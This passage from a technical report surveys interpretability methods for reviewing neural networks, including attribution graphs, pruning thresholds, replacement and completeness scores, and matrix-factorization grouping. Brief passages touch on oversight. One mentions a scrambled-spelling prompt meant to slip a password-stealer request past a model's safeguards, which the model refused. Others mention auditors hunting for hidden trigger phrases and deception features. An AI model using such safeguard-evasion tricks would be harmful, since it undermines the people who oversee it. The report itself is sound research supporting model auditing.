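Their other results are less consistent. Probabilities should have fallen in between but gave a distance of 6.79, worse than either. When the researchers fitted explanations only to the model's top answer, unrestricted numbers gave the *largest* distance for the same model, 15.08 against 7.13 for present or absent. They also assumed the ranking of the formats and didn't test them on people. The experiment shows that a simpler format can reduce accuracy, but not how much it helps people understand.

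### Does an output depend on many components?

How much completeness conflicts with comprehensibility varies from task to task. In GPT-2 small, each attention head operates at each token position, and Wang and colleagues' circuit used only 1.1 percent of these head-and-position pairs to achieve 87 percent of the model's performance on its task. A circuit that small might be explained briefly, but its high incompleteness scores indicate that the explanation would leave out other ways the model could do the same task.

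Automatic searches for small circuits on this task can do much worse. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness scores for GPT-2 circuits that keep 5 percent of the connections. A score of 1 normally means that the circuit fully reproduces the model's performance. With one search method, a circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on those same sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, who chose heads by hand and counted heads rather than connections. But they suggest that a small circuit isn't necessarily useful to a reviewer, and that a circuit found on one kind of sentence may not work on another.

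### Better units can improve both sides

A tool can sometimes show fewer entries without discarding information. If two channels always fire in the same proportion, a single number describes both, so the tool can drop the second. It can also drop features with zero activation, at least when explaining a single output. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* similarly notes that in image networks, many channels and positions act together and many others hardly act at all. A list of well-chosen groups can therefore preserve more information than an equally long list of channels.

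Better groups could remove the misleading zero that the cancelling channel produces. A tool could put the position where the channel supports "Labrador" in one group and the position where it opposes "Labrador" in another, and both groups would mean something to a reviewer. The 2018 article describes a grouping method that tries to separate a channel's activity in this way when its attributions differ between positions.

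Feature dictionaries are a more ambitious attempt to find better units, but they also lose information, because the features don't fully reproduce the model's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computing power.

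Researchers can put the missing part back as an error node, which makes the account complete. But Sharkey and colleagues object that error nodes contain "everything else", so a reviewer learns nothing from them about what the model did. A larger dictionary with fewer features active at once would leave a smaller error. At the extreme, though, the dictionary would have one feature for every piece of data and would be no easier to read than the data.

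Researchers could also train models to be easier to take apart. Sharkey and colleagues discuss methods such as restricting how many components can be active at once, but report that many attempts had not matched the performance of ordinary models. Better units can make a display both clearer and more complete than a list of neurons, but none of the methods they review fully removes the conflict.

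### A few at a time, or a few in total?

The claim that a reviewer can use only a few components is much more plausible for a single moment than for a whole working day. An interactive tool can show ten groups, let the reviewer open one, and then show ten components inside it. Over an afternoon, a reviewer could see hundreds of components with no more than ten on the screen at once. Gilpin and colleagues similarly recommend that systems offer more detailed descriptions as well as simple ones, and that researchers judge a method by how it performs across the range from simplest to most complete.

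Interaction doesn't help with components that the reviewer never opens, and the summary still determines which ones they open. Opening the cancelling channel would reveal the +5 and the −5, but a reviewer with limited time has little reason to open an entry marked zero. Some components also can't be understood one at a time. In the two-detector example, a reviewer who studied A and B separately would have to compare them to notice that the output needs both.

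### When fuller explanations worked better

If people can use only a little information, adding more should eventually make their understanding worse. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, expected to see this in a study of a music recommender. They distinguished an explanation's soundness (how truthful each part is) from its completeness (how much of the system it describes). An explanation is less sound if it replaces the system's real rules with simpler ones, and less complete if it leaves some of the rules out.

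Their recommender worked in two steps. It first found the 15 people, out of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, whose taste was closest to the participant's, and used their favorites to choose artists. It then picked songs by a vote of 100 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on properties such as tempo and loudness. The researchers recruited 17 people without a background in computer science and assigned them at random to four groups, each with a different set of explanations on paper:

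| Soundness and completeness | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Confidence shown | Flow chart of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | sample of the 100 real trees | 15 | yes | yes |
| Medium, medium | one tree that approximates them | 10 | yes | no |
| High, low | sample of the 100 real trees | 5 | no | no |
| Low, high | a "tree" with a single property | 15 | yes | yes |

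Participants listened to up to eight recommended songs. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it, and at the end they answered a questionnaire. Kulesza and colleagues subtracted the number of incorrect statements each person made about the system from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10.

The researchers expected the fullest explanations to overload people and the medium ones to work best. Instead, people with the fullest explanations had three of the four highest scores, and most of those with medium explanations scored near the bottom. People in the two groups with high completeness made an average of 5.5 correct mentions of properties that the system used, compared with 4.3 in the other two groups. They also made fewer mistakes about properties, with an average of 4.6 compared with 6.3.

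People who saw the real trees but little else about the system had some of the lowest scores. Participants in the two groups that saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others (7.0 times against 3.3). The fullest set still worked, perhaps because the flow chart showed people how the trees fitted into the system. Half of the people who described the choice of artists correctly had referred to the flow chart.

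This study was small, with four or five people in each group, and the researchers presented it as qualitative, so the differences may be largely due to who happened to be in each group. Even the fullest set of explanations showed only four of the 100 trees for each song, so the result is consistent with the conclusion that a usable explanation must leave things out. It counts against the stronger claim that the shorter of two explanations is always easier to understand. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* mentions two other studies in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable, alongside the apartment-price experiments, in which larger models were harder to predict.

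The flow chart that Kulesza and colleagues added also differs from another twenty features in a list because it explained how the other sheets related to one another. A tool for reviewing language models might do better to use its limited space for that kind of context than for more components.

### Explanations that persuade

When an explanation has to leave things out, the obvious way to choose them is by what readers find helpful. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, saw a danger in this. A *descriptive* explanation matches the model as closely as its format allows, while a *persuasive* one matches it less closely to suit the reader. By this definition, cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 to make it readable is persuasion, even though nobody means to deceive.

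Herman worries about what happens when researchers choose between explanations by testing them on people. People tend to trust and understand explanations that agree with what they already believe, so those explanations score well. Journals publish the methods with the best scores, and other researchers copy them. Over time, methods could come to match readers' expectations more closely than they match the models. If those expectations are wrong, explanations will score better for sharing the mistake. This is the worst kind of error for a reviewer, because an explanation that confirms what the reviewer expected gives no reason to keep looking.

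Herman argues this without experimental evidence, but a result from *HIVE* (2021), which tested visual explanations with human participants, makes the concern more plausible. Participants found 60 percent of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model got the answer right, though the explanations could still have been true, since an accurate account of why a model went wrong can also be convincing.

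One remedy Herman proposes is for researchers to first build the most accurate explanation they can in a given format and measure how closely it matches the model, without involving people. They would then simplify the explanation as a separate step and test that step on people. With the decision tree, anyone could compare the 10-level version with the 40-level version and see how much less closely the shorter one matches the model. The same approach would work for a display of components, because a tool can compute all the attributions before selecting which ones to show.

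Herman's other proposal is to include the reader's beliefs in the formula that produces the explanation, with a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the reader trusts their own judgment over the explanation. This would make the influence of those beliefs explicit, but Herman acknowledges that finding out what people know takes a lot of work and is never complete. Separating the steps looks far more practical.

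Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to increase people's trust by giving them a simplified description whose limitations they can't understand. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* sets a related standard for interfaces, that using the information on the screen should not lead people to false conclusions about the model. Both allow an explanation to be incomplete, as long as it doesn't mislead the reader.

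By that standard, a display can fail even if every number in it is correct. "Total contribution: 0" is true of the cancelling channel, but most readers would think the channel played no part. Showing "+5 and −5" would prevent that mistake, and a warning that large effects cancel might too. A list of 20 features out of a million could meet the standard, as long as the reviewer doesn't assume that the model has no deception feature because none is listed.

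However, telling people what a display covers may not be enough. Kulesza and colleagues' participants all had a full list of the information the recommender used, yet every one of them assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. They were also poor at judging how accurate and how complete their explanations were. Their ratings of the two differed by only 1.5 points on average on a 21-point scale. People given oversimplified explanations that covered the whole system rightly doubted their accuracy but wrongly thought the explanations left a lot out.

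To find out whether a display misleads reviewers, designers would have to ask them what they now believe about the model, such as whether the output would change without a certain channel, and then run the model to check. They can't find this out by asking reviewers whether the display seems complete.

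## Selecting which components to show

A tool can compute an attribution for every component of a model, but it still needs a score to rank the components and a cutoff for which ones to show. Reviewers won't know what fell below the cutoff unless they look for it.

### Ranking by activation, attribution or contrast

Suppose an image network labels a photograph "Labrador retriever" and ranks "golden retriever" second. The table shows invented values for four neurons at one position in the image.

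| Neuron | Activation | Contribution to "Labrador" | Contribution to "golden retriever" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 6.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Dog's snout | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Floppy ear | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Short coat | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If a tool can show only one neuron, ranking by activation selects the fur neuron, ranking by contribution to the Labrador score selects the floppy-ear neuron, and ranking by the difference in contribution between the two breeds selects the short-coat neuron. The difference shows why the network chose one breed over the other, which is usually what a reviewer wants to know about a mistake. The snout neuron ranks second by activation and by contribution, but it adds 1.5 to both scores, so it doesn't affect which breed scores higher.

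For years, tools have let users compare the components behind two possible outputs. The opening diagram of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* selects channels by their attribution to two candidate classes, so that readers can see why one class scored higher. For language models, *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), can likewise attribute the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens.

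A tool can also compare the prompt of interest with a version that has one detail changed, such as a different name. The tool multiplies the gradient by the *change* in each feature's activation instead of the activation itself. Features that are equally active on both prompts score zero and drop out of the list.

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, tested this score against plain activation on the "Mary and John" task. They kept only the 50, 100 or 200 highest-ranked feature activations on each prompt and measured how far the output probabilities were from the original model's. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match.

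On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the top 50 features by activation gave an average divergence of 1.29, and the top 200 gave 1.18. Ranking by the contrast-based attribution gave 0.91 and 0.52 respectively, so 50 features chosen by attribution did better than 200 chosen by activation. On Llama-3.2-1B, those two selections did about equally well. The advantage of attribution was much smaller on a task involving code documentation, where 50 features on Gemma gave 0.43 by activation and 0.41 by attribution.

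Scores based on a single gradient can be zero where a component's effect has leveled off. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) addresses this by adapting integrated gradients to the connections between components. The method uses gradients at points between the two prompts' activations, and it found more faithful circuits than the single-gradient version.

### How long the list has to be

How much a short list covers depends on how quickly the contributions shrink. Suppose a layer has 500 channels and each channel's share of the total attribution is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The second channel then contributes half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. If all the contributions are positive, the top $k$ channels hold a share of

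$$\frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{k}}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{500}}$$

The sum in the denominator is about 6.79, which gives these shares:

| Channels shown | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 10 | 43% |
| 32 | 60% |
| 129 | 80% |
| 356 | 95% |

The first ten channels account for much of the total, but going from 60 to 80 percent takes almost a hundred more. A list of 32 channels, the longest that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested with people, would leave out 40 percent.

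Real contributions may not follow this 1/rank pattern. If the shares were proportional to 1/rank², three channels would be enough to cover 80 percent of the total, and if all the channels contributed equally, it would take 400 channels. A list that always showed the top 20 would look the same to the reviewer in every case, but it would cover 97 percent of the total with shares proportional to 1/rank², 53 percent with 1/rank, and 4 percent with equal shares.

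Alternatively, a tool can add components from the top of the ranking until their contributions reach a fixed share of the total, say 80 percent. The reviewer then knows how much the list covers, but it may be too long to read.

### Attribution graphs

Ranking gets harder when components act through one another. In the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, the nodes are prompt tokens, active features, error nodes and candidate outputs, and the edges are the direct effects between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

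The method ranks each node by its influence on the output over all paths, then removes the weakest nodes and edges (pruning). Ranking nodes only by their direct edge to the output would miss many that matter. In the acronym example, features for the word "Analytics" affect the output "DAG" mostly indirectly, through later features that promote the letter A.

A toy graph with invented numbers can show the steps. Suppose a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The graph contains two words from the prompt, three features and one error node.

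**Step 1: normalize the edges.** The "basketball" feature receives 4 from the word "Jordan", 2 from the "say a sport" feature, 2 from a "celebrities" feature and −2 from the error node. The algorithm drops the minus sign and divides each number by the total, 10, so that the inputs add up to 1. Doing this for every node that has inputs gives:

| Receiving node | Normalized inputs |
|---|---|
| "celebrities" feature | "Jordan" 1.0 |
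| "say a sport" feature | "sport" 0.8, error 0.2 |
| "basketball" feature | "Jordan" 0.4, "say a sport" 0.2, "celebrities" 0.2, error 0.2 |
| Output | "basketball" 0.5, "say a sport" 0.4, error 0.1 |

**Step 2: add up the paths.** The strength of a path is the product of its edges. The "say a sport" feature reaches the output directly with a strength of 0.4, and through the "basketball" feature with a strength of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so its influence is 0.5. If $A$ is the matrix of normalized edges, the influences over paths of every length are the entries of

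$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. When there are several candidate outputs, the algorithm weights each by its probability. In the toy graph, the influences on the output are:

- "basketball" feature: 0.5
- "say a sport" feature: 0.5
- the word "sport": 0.4
- the word "Jordan": 0.3
- error node: 0.3
- "celebrities" feature: 0.1

In the third step, the algorithm ranks the nodes by influence, keeps the top nodes that together account for a set share of the total influence (80 percent by default), and removes the rest. Lowering this threshold from 100 percent removes the "celebrities" feature first.

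**Step 4 removes edges.** The algorithm normalizes the smaller graph again and scores each edge by multiplying its normalized weight by the influence of the node it leads to. Without "celebrities", the "basketball" feature has inputs of 4, 2 and −2, so the edge from "Jordan" is now 4/8 = 0.5. Multiplying this by the "basketball" feature's influence of 0.5 gives the edge a score of 0.25. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges until their scores add up to 98 percent of the total.

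Taking absolute values keeps evidence against the output in view, because features that lower the output's score count as much as features that raise it. However, a feature whose positive and negative effects cancel can then have a large influence but no net effect, so switching it off would change nothing.

### Scoring a graph

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from nodes that a reviewer can inspect. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, define them as follows:

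- **Replacement score:** the share of the influence on the output that runs all the way from the words of the prompt without passing through an error node.
- **Completeness score:** the share of each node's input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, averaged over the nodes, with more influential nodes counting for more.

The replacement score is the probability that a random walk backward from the output ends at a word rather than an error node. The normalized edges give the probability of each step, and every walk ends at a word or an error node because neither has inputs. In the toy graph, 0.4 of the walks end at "sport", 0.3 at "Jordan" and 0.3 at the error node, so the replacement score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.70.

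For the completeness score, the output gets 90 percent of its input from nodes other than the error node, the "basketball" and "say a sport" features get 80 percent each, and "celebrities" gets 100 percent. Their weights are their influences, and the output itself has a weight of 1:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 1.0}{1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1} = \frac{1.8}{2.1} \approx 0.86$$

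Once the tool prunes a node, that node counts as an error. Without "celebrities", the toy graph's replacement score falls to 0.60 and its completeness score to 0.80.

The completeness score penalizes errors less than the replacement score does, especially when paths are long. If each step in a five-step chain gets 10 percent of its input from errors, completeness is 0.90, but the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, because it counts only paths with no errors at any step.

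This helps explain why cross-layer transcoders have much higher replacement scores than single-layer ones but only slightly higher completeness scores. On a prompt about telephone interviews with patent examiners, Ameisen and colleagues got replacement scores of 0.61 with the cross-layer version and 0.37 with the single-layer version, and completeness scores of 0.80 and 0.78. Cross-layer features can skip over layers, which shortens the paths. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with the single-layer version.

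Neither score measures whether a person can understand the graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from the model's own neurons and points out that a graph containing every neuron has a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph has no error nodes because it doesn't have to reconstruct anything, but it would be practically impossible to read.

### What is left after pruning

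With the default thresholds, Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of about 500, while the graph explains about 20 percent less of the behavior. This is a good tradeoff, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which they consider too much to interpret all at once.

They also report how the result depends on the threshold for one short prompt, in which the model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group":

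| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The returns diminish, as in the 1/rank example. Going from 27 to 55 nodes raises the score by 0.12, while adding 99 nodes to go from 137 to 236 raises it by only 0.04.

These figures give no particular reason to stop at 80 percent. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep important paths while making the graphs manageable. The node threshold has nevertheless become a convention. Hanna and colleagues use 80 percent for nodes and 95 percent for edges in their library's example code, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the same values for its own graphs.

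Reading the remaining components is slow. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) states that a graph for a short factual prompt on Gemma-2-2B usually has 600 to 5,000 features, and cites a report that an experienced reader needs about two hours per prompt.

Researchers remove more components by hand before they publish a diagram. Ameisen and colleagues leave out features that are "boring" but necessary, such as those for "this is a math problem" when the model is adding numbers. They deliberately didn't measure how much of the model's behavior the simplified diagrams explain.

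Birardi and Paulo's figures give an idea of how much this last cut can leave out. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a public graph with 21 hand-picked features has a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. Their automatic method selected 458 features, which score 0.83 and 0.53. A person could study the hand-picked graph in an afternoon, but most of the influence on the answer runs outside it.

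Still, the few features that people pick can be the right ones. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the 49 states other than Texas, weakened the features for each prompt's state, and strengthened the features from the Dallas graph to see whether the model would answer "Austin". It did for 38 states with the hand-picked Dallas features and for 40 with the automatically selected ones. Features chosen only by influence worked for at most 6 states, even when about 100 were used.

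The score that attribution graphs rely on fails badly here, probably because many influential features have the same effect whichever state is involved. A feature for the word "capital" helps the model name *some* capital city, so it ranks high on the Dallas prompt. But strengthening it can't change the answer from Sacramento to Austin because, like the snout neuron, it raises several answers at once. Influence on a single output is therefore a good guide to what the model needed to produce that kind of answer, but a poor one to why it gave that particular answer.

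### Estimated influence and measured effects

Influence is calculated on a simplified model, so it may not match what happens in the real one. To check, Ameisen and colleagues individually switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. The sizes of these changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly. They also measured how much removing each feature changed the output. Influence over all paths predicted this best, followed by the direct edge to the output and then by activation.

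A correlation of 0.72 makes influence useful for deciding what to look at first, but the test's design accounts for some of the agreement. The experiments keep the model's attention patterns fixed at their values from the original prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the direct effects of one feature on another almost certain to match the graph. The experiments therefore test whether the graph is right only through the indirect effects.

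A reviewer can trust a short chain of features more than a long one. When researchers changed activations in both the simplified model and the real one, the resulting changes one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The errors grew from layer to layer, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse.

### Newer methods of selection

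A transcoder that limits how many features can be active leaves some out before there is a graph to prune. The limit is usually the same for every layer, which Zhuo and colleagues found wasteful because the middle layers are much harder to reconstruct than the others.

A transcoder for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B ranks the features of all layers together for each token and keeps the top 360. This gives most of the middle layers 12 to 14 features each, instead of 10, and the last layer fewer than one on average. Over 100 prompts, the replacement score rose from 0.577 to 0.617 and the completeness score from 0.894 to 0.902. The total number of features stayed the same, so reviewers had no more to read. The gain is modest, though, and the transcoder still left 27 percent of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained.

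Scores from different projects are hard to compare. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These higher scores don't show that its graphs are better, because it covers the smaller models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, and Zhuo and colleagues excluded prompts whose next token was easy to predict.

Learned features may not always beat neurons. On 30 prompts, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested transcoders against graphs built from a limited number of neurons. With 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but another did not. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found neurons clearly worse on all their measures, so the advantage of learned features seems to depend on the dictionary.

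*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ranking with training. Every block, attention head, MLP and neuron gets a mask between 0 and 1. At 1, the component passes on its activation from the real prompt, for example "The war started in 1950 and ended in 19". At 0, it passes on its activation from a changed prompt, such as the same sentence with 1901 as the starting year. Training adjusts all the masks together to keep the output close to the original with as few components as possible. Switching off a block also switches off everything inside it.

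This method produced smaller circuits than earlier methods and needed 5 to 10 times less memory. Haider and colleagues also found that coarser methods had marked components as important even though many of the neurons inside them were irrelevant to the task. A display that highlights a whole MLP may therefore point the reviewer to thousands of neurons that don't matter. The model needed all of its MLP blocks to complete the "Mary and John" sentences, but it could do without most of them to name a later year.

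### Small effects that add up

Any cutoff removes the components with the smallest scores, but their combined effect can matter. In the 1/rank example, a threshold of 80 percent hides 371 channels. None contributes more than 0.12 percent of the total, but together they contribute 20 percent. If the visible channels favored "Labrador" by 10 percent of the total, the hidden ones could reverse the result, even though no single one would look worth investigating.

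Other components have almost no effect alone and a large effect in combination. Chen and colleagues measure this as synergy. If $M$ is how much of the model's original behavior returns when the researchers restore a set of features, the synergy of features $b$ and $c$ is

$$M(\{b, c\}) - M(\{b\}) - M(\{c\})$$

The network from the previous section that outputs the smaller of two activations is an extreme case. Restoring only one detector recovers nothing and restoring both recovers everything, so their synergy is 1, even though one of them would have a gradient of zero.

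Chen and colleagues find such features by testing each feature near the cutoff in combination with eight of those already selected. They move it up the ranking if the combination works better than the parts. With 50 features on Gemma-2-2B, this lowered the average divergence on the "Mary and John" task from 0.91 to 0.82. With 100 features the gain was 0.01, and with 200 there was none. The simpler method of patching features to see what changed did as well with 50 features (0.81) but hardly improved with more.

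The search covers only pairs, and only features that nearly made the list, so it would miss a feature far down the ranking that matters in a group of five. Even with 200 features, the selected circuits recovered only 55 percent of Gemma's preference for the right name and 43 percent of Llama's. Chen and colleagues say that people's understanding deteriorates with 400 or more features, and they leave such large selections out of their main results. They did not test this on people, and the experiments described earlier suggest that people can have trouble with far fewer.

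### What an attribution graph leaves out

A reviewer can recover weak components by lowering the cutoff, but other parts of the computation are missing from the graph at any cutoff or appear only in a form the reviewer can't interpret.

**Error nodes.** An error node shows that something the dictionary failed to capture affected the output, but not what it was. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals to get past the model's safeguards. The model refused, and the graph contains features related to refusal. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. The prompt was unlike most of the transcoder's training text. This is a problem for safety reviews, because reviewers are often interested in unusual prompts.

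The graph takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't show why the model attended to particular earlier tokens. In the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", most likely by looking for an earlier "Aunt" and attending to the word that followed. But the graph only has edges from features for the earlier "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", so a reviewer would learn that the model copied the name but not how it found it.

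The gap is more serious when finding the right token is the whole task. Given three options for the year World War II ended, the model answers "B", for 1945. The graph traces this to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers later found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and experiments confirmed that they are crucial.

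Attention can also distort the ranking. In the acronym example, the word "National" has very little influence on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the influence score doesn't count. A pruning algorithm could therefore remove a component that acts mainly through attention, and the reviewer would assume it was unimportant. Hanna and colleagues mention recent work that tries to address this with dictionaries for attention layers, but the graphs in their own library still often miss features that matter for attention.

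**Suppressed features.** A graph normally contains only active features, but a feature can also matter because something kept it inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress "can't answer" features. When the model makes up a fact about someone it doesn't know, the reviewer needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off. None of the rankings above include features with zero activation, and every prompt has tens of millions of them.

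### Contrasting prompts

Comparing prompts can recover some of these inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues prompted a model about Michael Jordan and about an invented "Michael Batkin", then looked at the features that were active on at least one of the two prompts. The "can't answer" features were active for Batkin but inactive for Jordan, which made them candidates for the Jordan graph. The comparison reduced tens of millions of inactive features to a set small enough for people to examine.

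It worked because the researchers already suspected that familiarity with the name made the difference. If the two prompts had differed in the sport instead of the person, they might never have seen the "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues consider needing a hypothesis first a drawback, since a main attraction of attribution graphs is that a person can explore them without one.

Choosing which prompts to compare is often the hard part for an auditor. If a model behaves badly only when a certain phrase appears, the auditor has to guess the phrase before a comparison can show its effect. If the fault is present on both prompts, the features behind it may be equally active on both, and a ranking by difference in activation will then put them at the bottom.

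Ameisen and colleagues suggest a search that would depend less on a good guess. A tool could switch off each active feature in turn and list the inactive features that turn on. This would find a feature that only one other feature suppresses, but it could miss one that several features suppress, because the others would still suppress it when any one of them was switched off.

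## Grouping components into fewer units

Besides using a stricter cutoff, a tool can shorten a display by merging components that act alike and showing each group as one entry. The members still count toward the total, but the reviewer no longer sees how they differ.

### Factorizing one layer

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* forms its groups with non-negative matrix factorization. For a layer with 14 by 14 positions and 500 channels, the method starts by flattening the block of activations into a table, with one row for each of the 196 positions and one column for each channel. It then approximates this table, $A$, as the product of two smaller ones:

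$$A \approx WH$$

With six groups, $W$ has 196 rows and 6 columns, and $H$ has 6 rows and 500 columns. Each column of $W$ maps where in the photograph one group is active, and the matching row of $H$ lists how much of each channel that group contains. No entry in either table may be negative. An algorithm adjusts both tables to make the squared differences between $A$ and $WH$ as small as it can.

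A toy case with three positions, three channels and invented activations shows what comes out:

| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Snout |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ear | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| On the nose | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Between them | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Two groups reproduce this table exactly. An "ear" group contains 4 of floppy ear and 2 of fur, and a "nose" group contains 1 of fur and 3 of snout. The spot between the ear and the nose has the ear group at half strength and the nose group at full strength, because ½ × (4, 2, 0) + (0, 1, 3) = (2, 2, 3), with the channels in the order floppy ear, fur, snout. The method can put a channel in more than one group, as it does here with fur.

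For the full layer, six groups need 196 × 6 = 1,176 numbers for the maps and 6 × 500 = 3,000 for the channel lists. These 4,176 numbers replace 98,000 activations, a reduction by a factor of about 23. A tool can show each group as a heat map and a picture of what activates that mix of channels, so the reviewer doesn't have to read the numbers. But the approximation can still be poor, and unlike an attribution graph, the display has no error node for whatever $WH$ fails to reproduce.

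Allowing no negative numbers suits GoogLeNet, whose activations are never below zero, and makes the groups easier to read. Without this constraint, the nose could be represented as "the whole dog, minus the ear". The constrained groups reproduce the activations less efficiently, but they seemed to the 2018 team more independent of one another and more meaningful, although the team did not measure this.

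### Choosing what the groups preserve

The table $A$ doesn't have to contain activations. The 2018 article describes three targets:

- **Activations**, to show what the network detected.
- **Gradients**, to show what would change its behavior.
- **Attributions**, to show what caused the present output.

The choice matters because the largest numbers dominate the squared error. In the Labrador example from the start of this report, the fur neuron fired more strongly than the ear neuron but contributed less to the answer. Groups fitted to the activations will reproduce the fur accurately and perhaps the ear less so, while groups fitted to the attributions will do the reverse. Gradients and attributions can be negative, which the plain method doesn't allow, so using them requires some extra changes to the table. A designer can also balance the three.

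### New groups for every image

Each set of groups applies to only one photograph, because the maps refer to positions in that photograph and channels that fire together there may not do so in others. For example, floppy ears and fur appear together in a photograph of a Labrador, but a photograph of a fur coat shows fur without ears. The 2018 article therefore advises against reusing groups and computes a new set for each image.

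This makes more work for an auditor. Six groups are easy to take in, but a hundred photographs produce 600, and the auditor has to learn each one. New concepts also slowed people down the most in the experiments with rules about aliens.

Factorizing two layers separately causes a similar problem. The groups in the earlier layer may not combine into the groups in the later one, so the reviewer can't follow how the network builds a dog's head out of its parts. To address this, the 2018 team divides each activation in the earlier layer among the later groups before factorizing, in proportion to the absolute value of its attribution to each group. An activation of 4.0 with an attribution of 3 to a "head" group and 1 to a "lawn" group becomes two entries, 3.0 and 1.0. If the same channel supports "head" at one position and "lawn" at another, the factorization then tends to put the two positions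 in separate groups.

Because the division uses absolute values, it can't distinguish a position that adds 5 to the "head" group from one that subtracts 5. The team was not confident in this method and expected a better one to replace it.

### Groups that carry over between texts

Language-model researchers have since used a similar factorization to find groups that apply to more than one input. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) did this with the neurons inside MLP blocks in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. They presented the work at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics as *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*.

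The original table has one row for each neuron and one column for each token in a large collection of text. One of the two smaller tables gives the mix of neurons in each group, and the other gives the strength of each group on each token. Only the strengths must be zero or more, which explains the "semi" in the method's name. The mixes can contain negative entries, which suits MLP activations better. To keep the groups small, the method keeps the largest few percent of the entries in each mix and sets the rest to zero. The table of strengths also shows which tokens gave rise to each group, so a reviewer can look up the passages behind it.

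Shafran and colleagues computed 100 to 400 groups per layer, far fewer than the tens of thousands of features in a typical dictionary. To test whether the groups stand for concepts, they had a language model describe each group from the passages where it was strongest. The language model then wrote five sentences that express the description and five neutral ones. For more than 75 percent of the groups, activations matched the group more closely on the sentences about the concept than on the neutral ones.

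That standard is easy to meet, since an average match of 0.11 against 0.10 would be enough. The groups scored about as high as publicly available sparse autoencoders and higher than autoencoders of the same size trained on the same text. The team thought small autoencoders could do better with more tuning.

Strengthening a group also changed what the model wrote. The researchers gave it the opening "I think that", strengthened one group at a time, and had a language model judge the continuations. They tried each group with both signs because some groups suppress a concept instead of promoting it. The groups steered the text toward their concepts better than the autoencoders' features did. They also beat directions computed from labeled examples of a concept, even though the factorization used no labels.

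Some neurons belong to more than one group. The groups for the days of the week share a core set of neurons, and each day's group also has a few of its own. A method that assigns every neuron to exactly one group can't represent this overlap.

### Do people recognize learned groups more easily?

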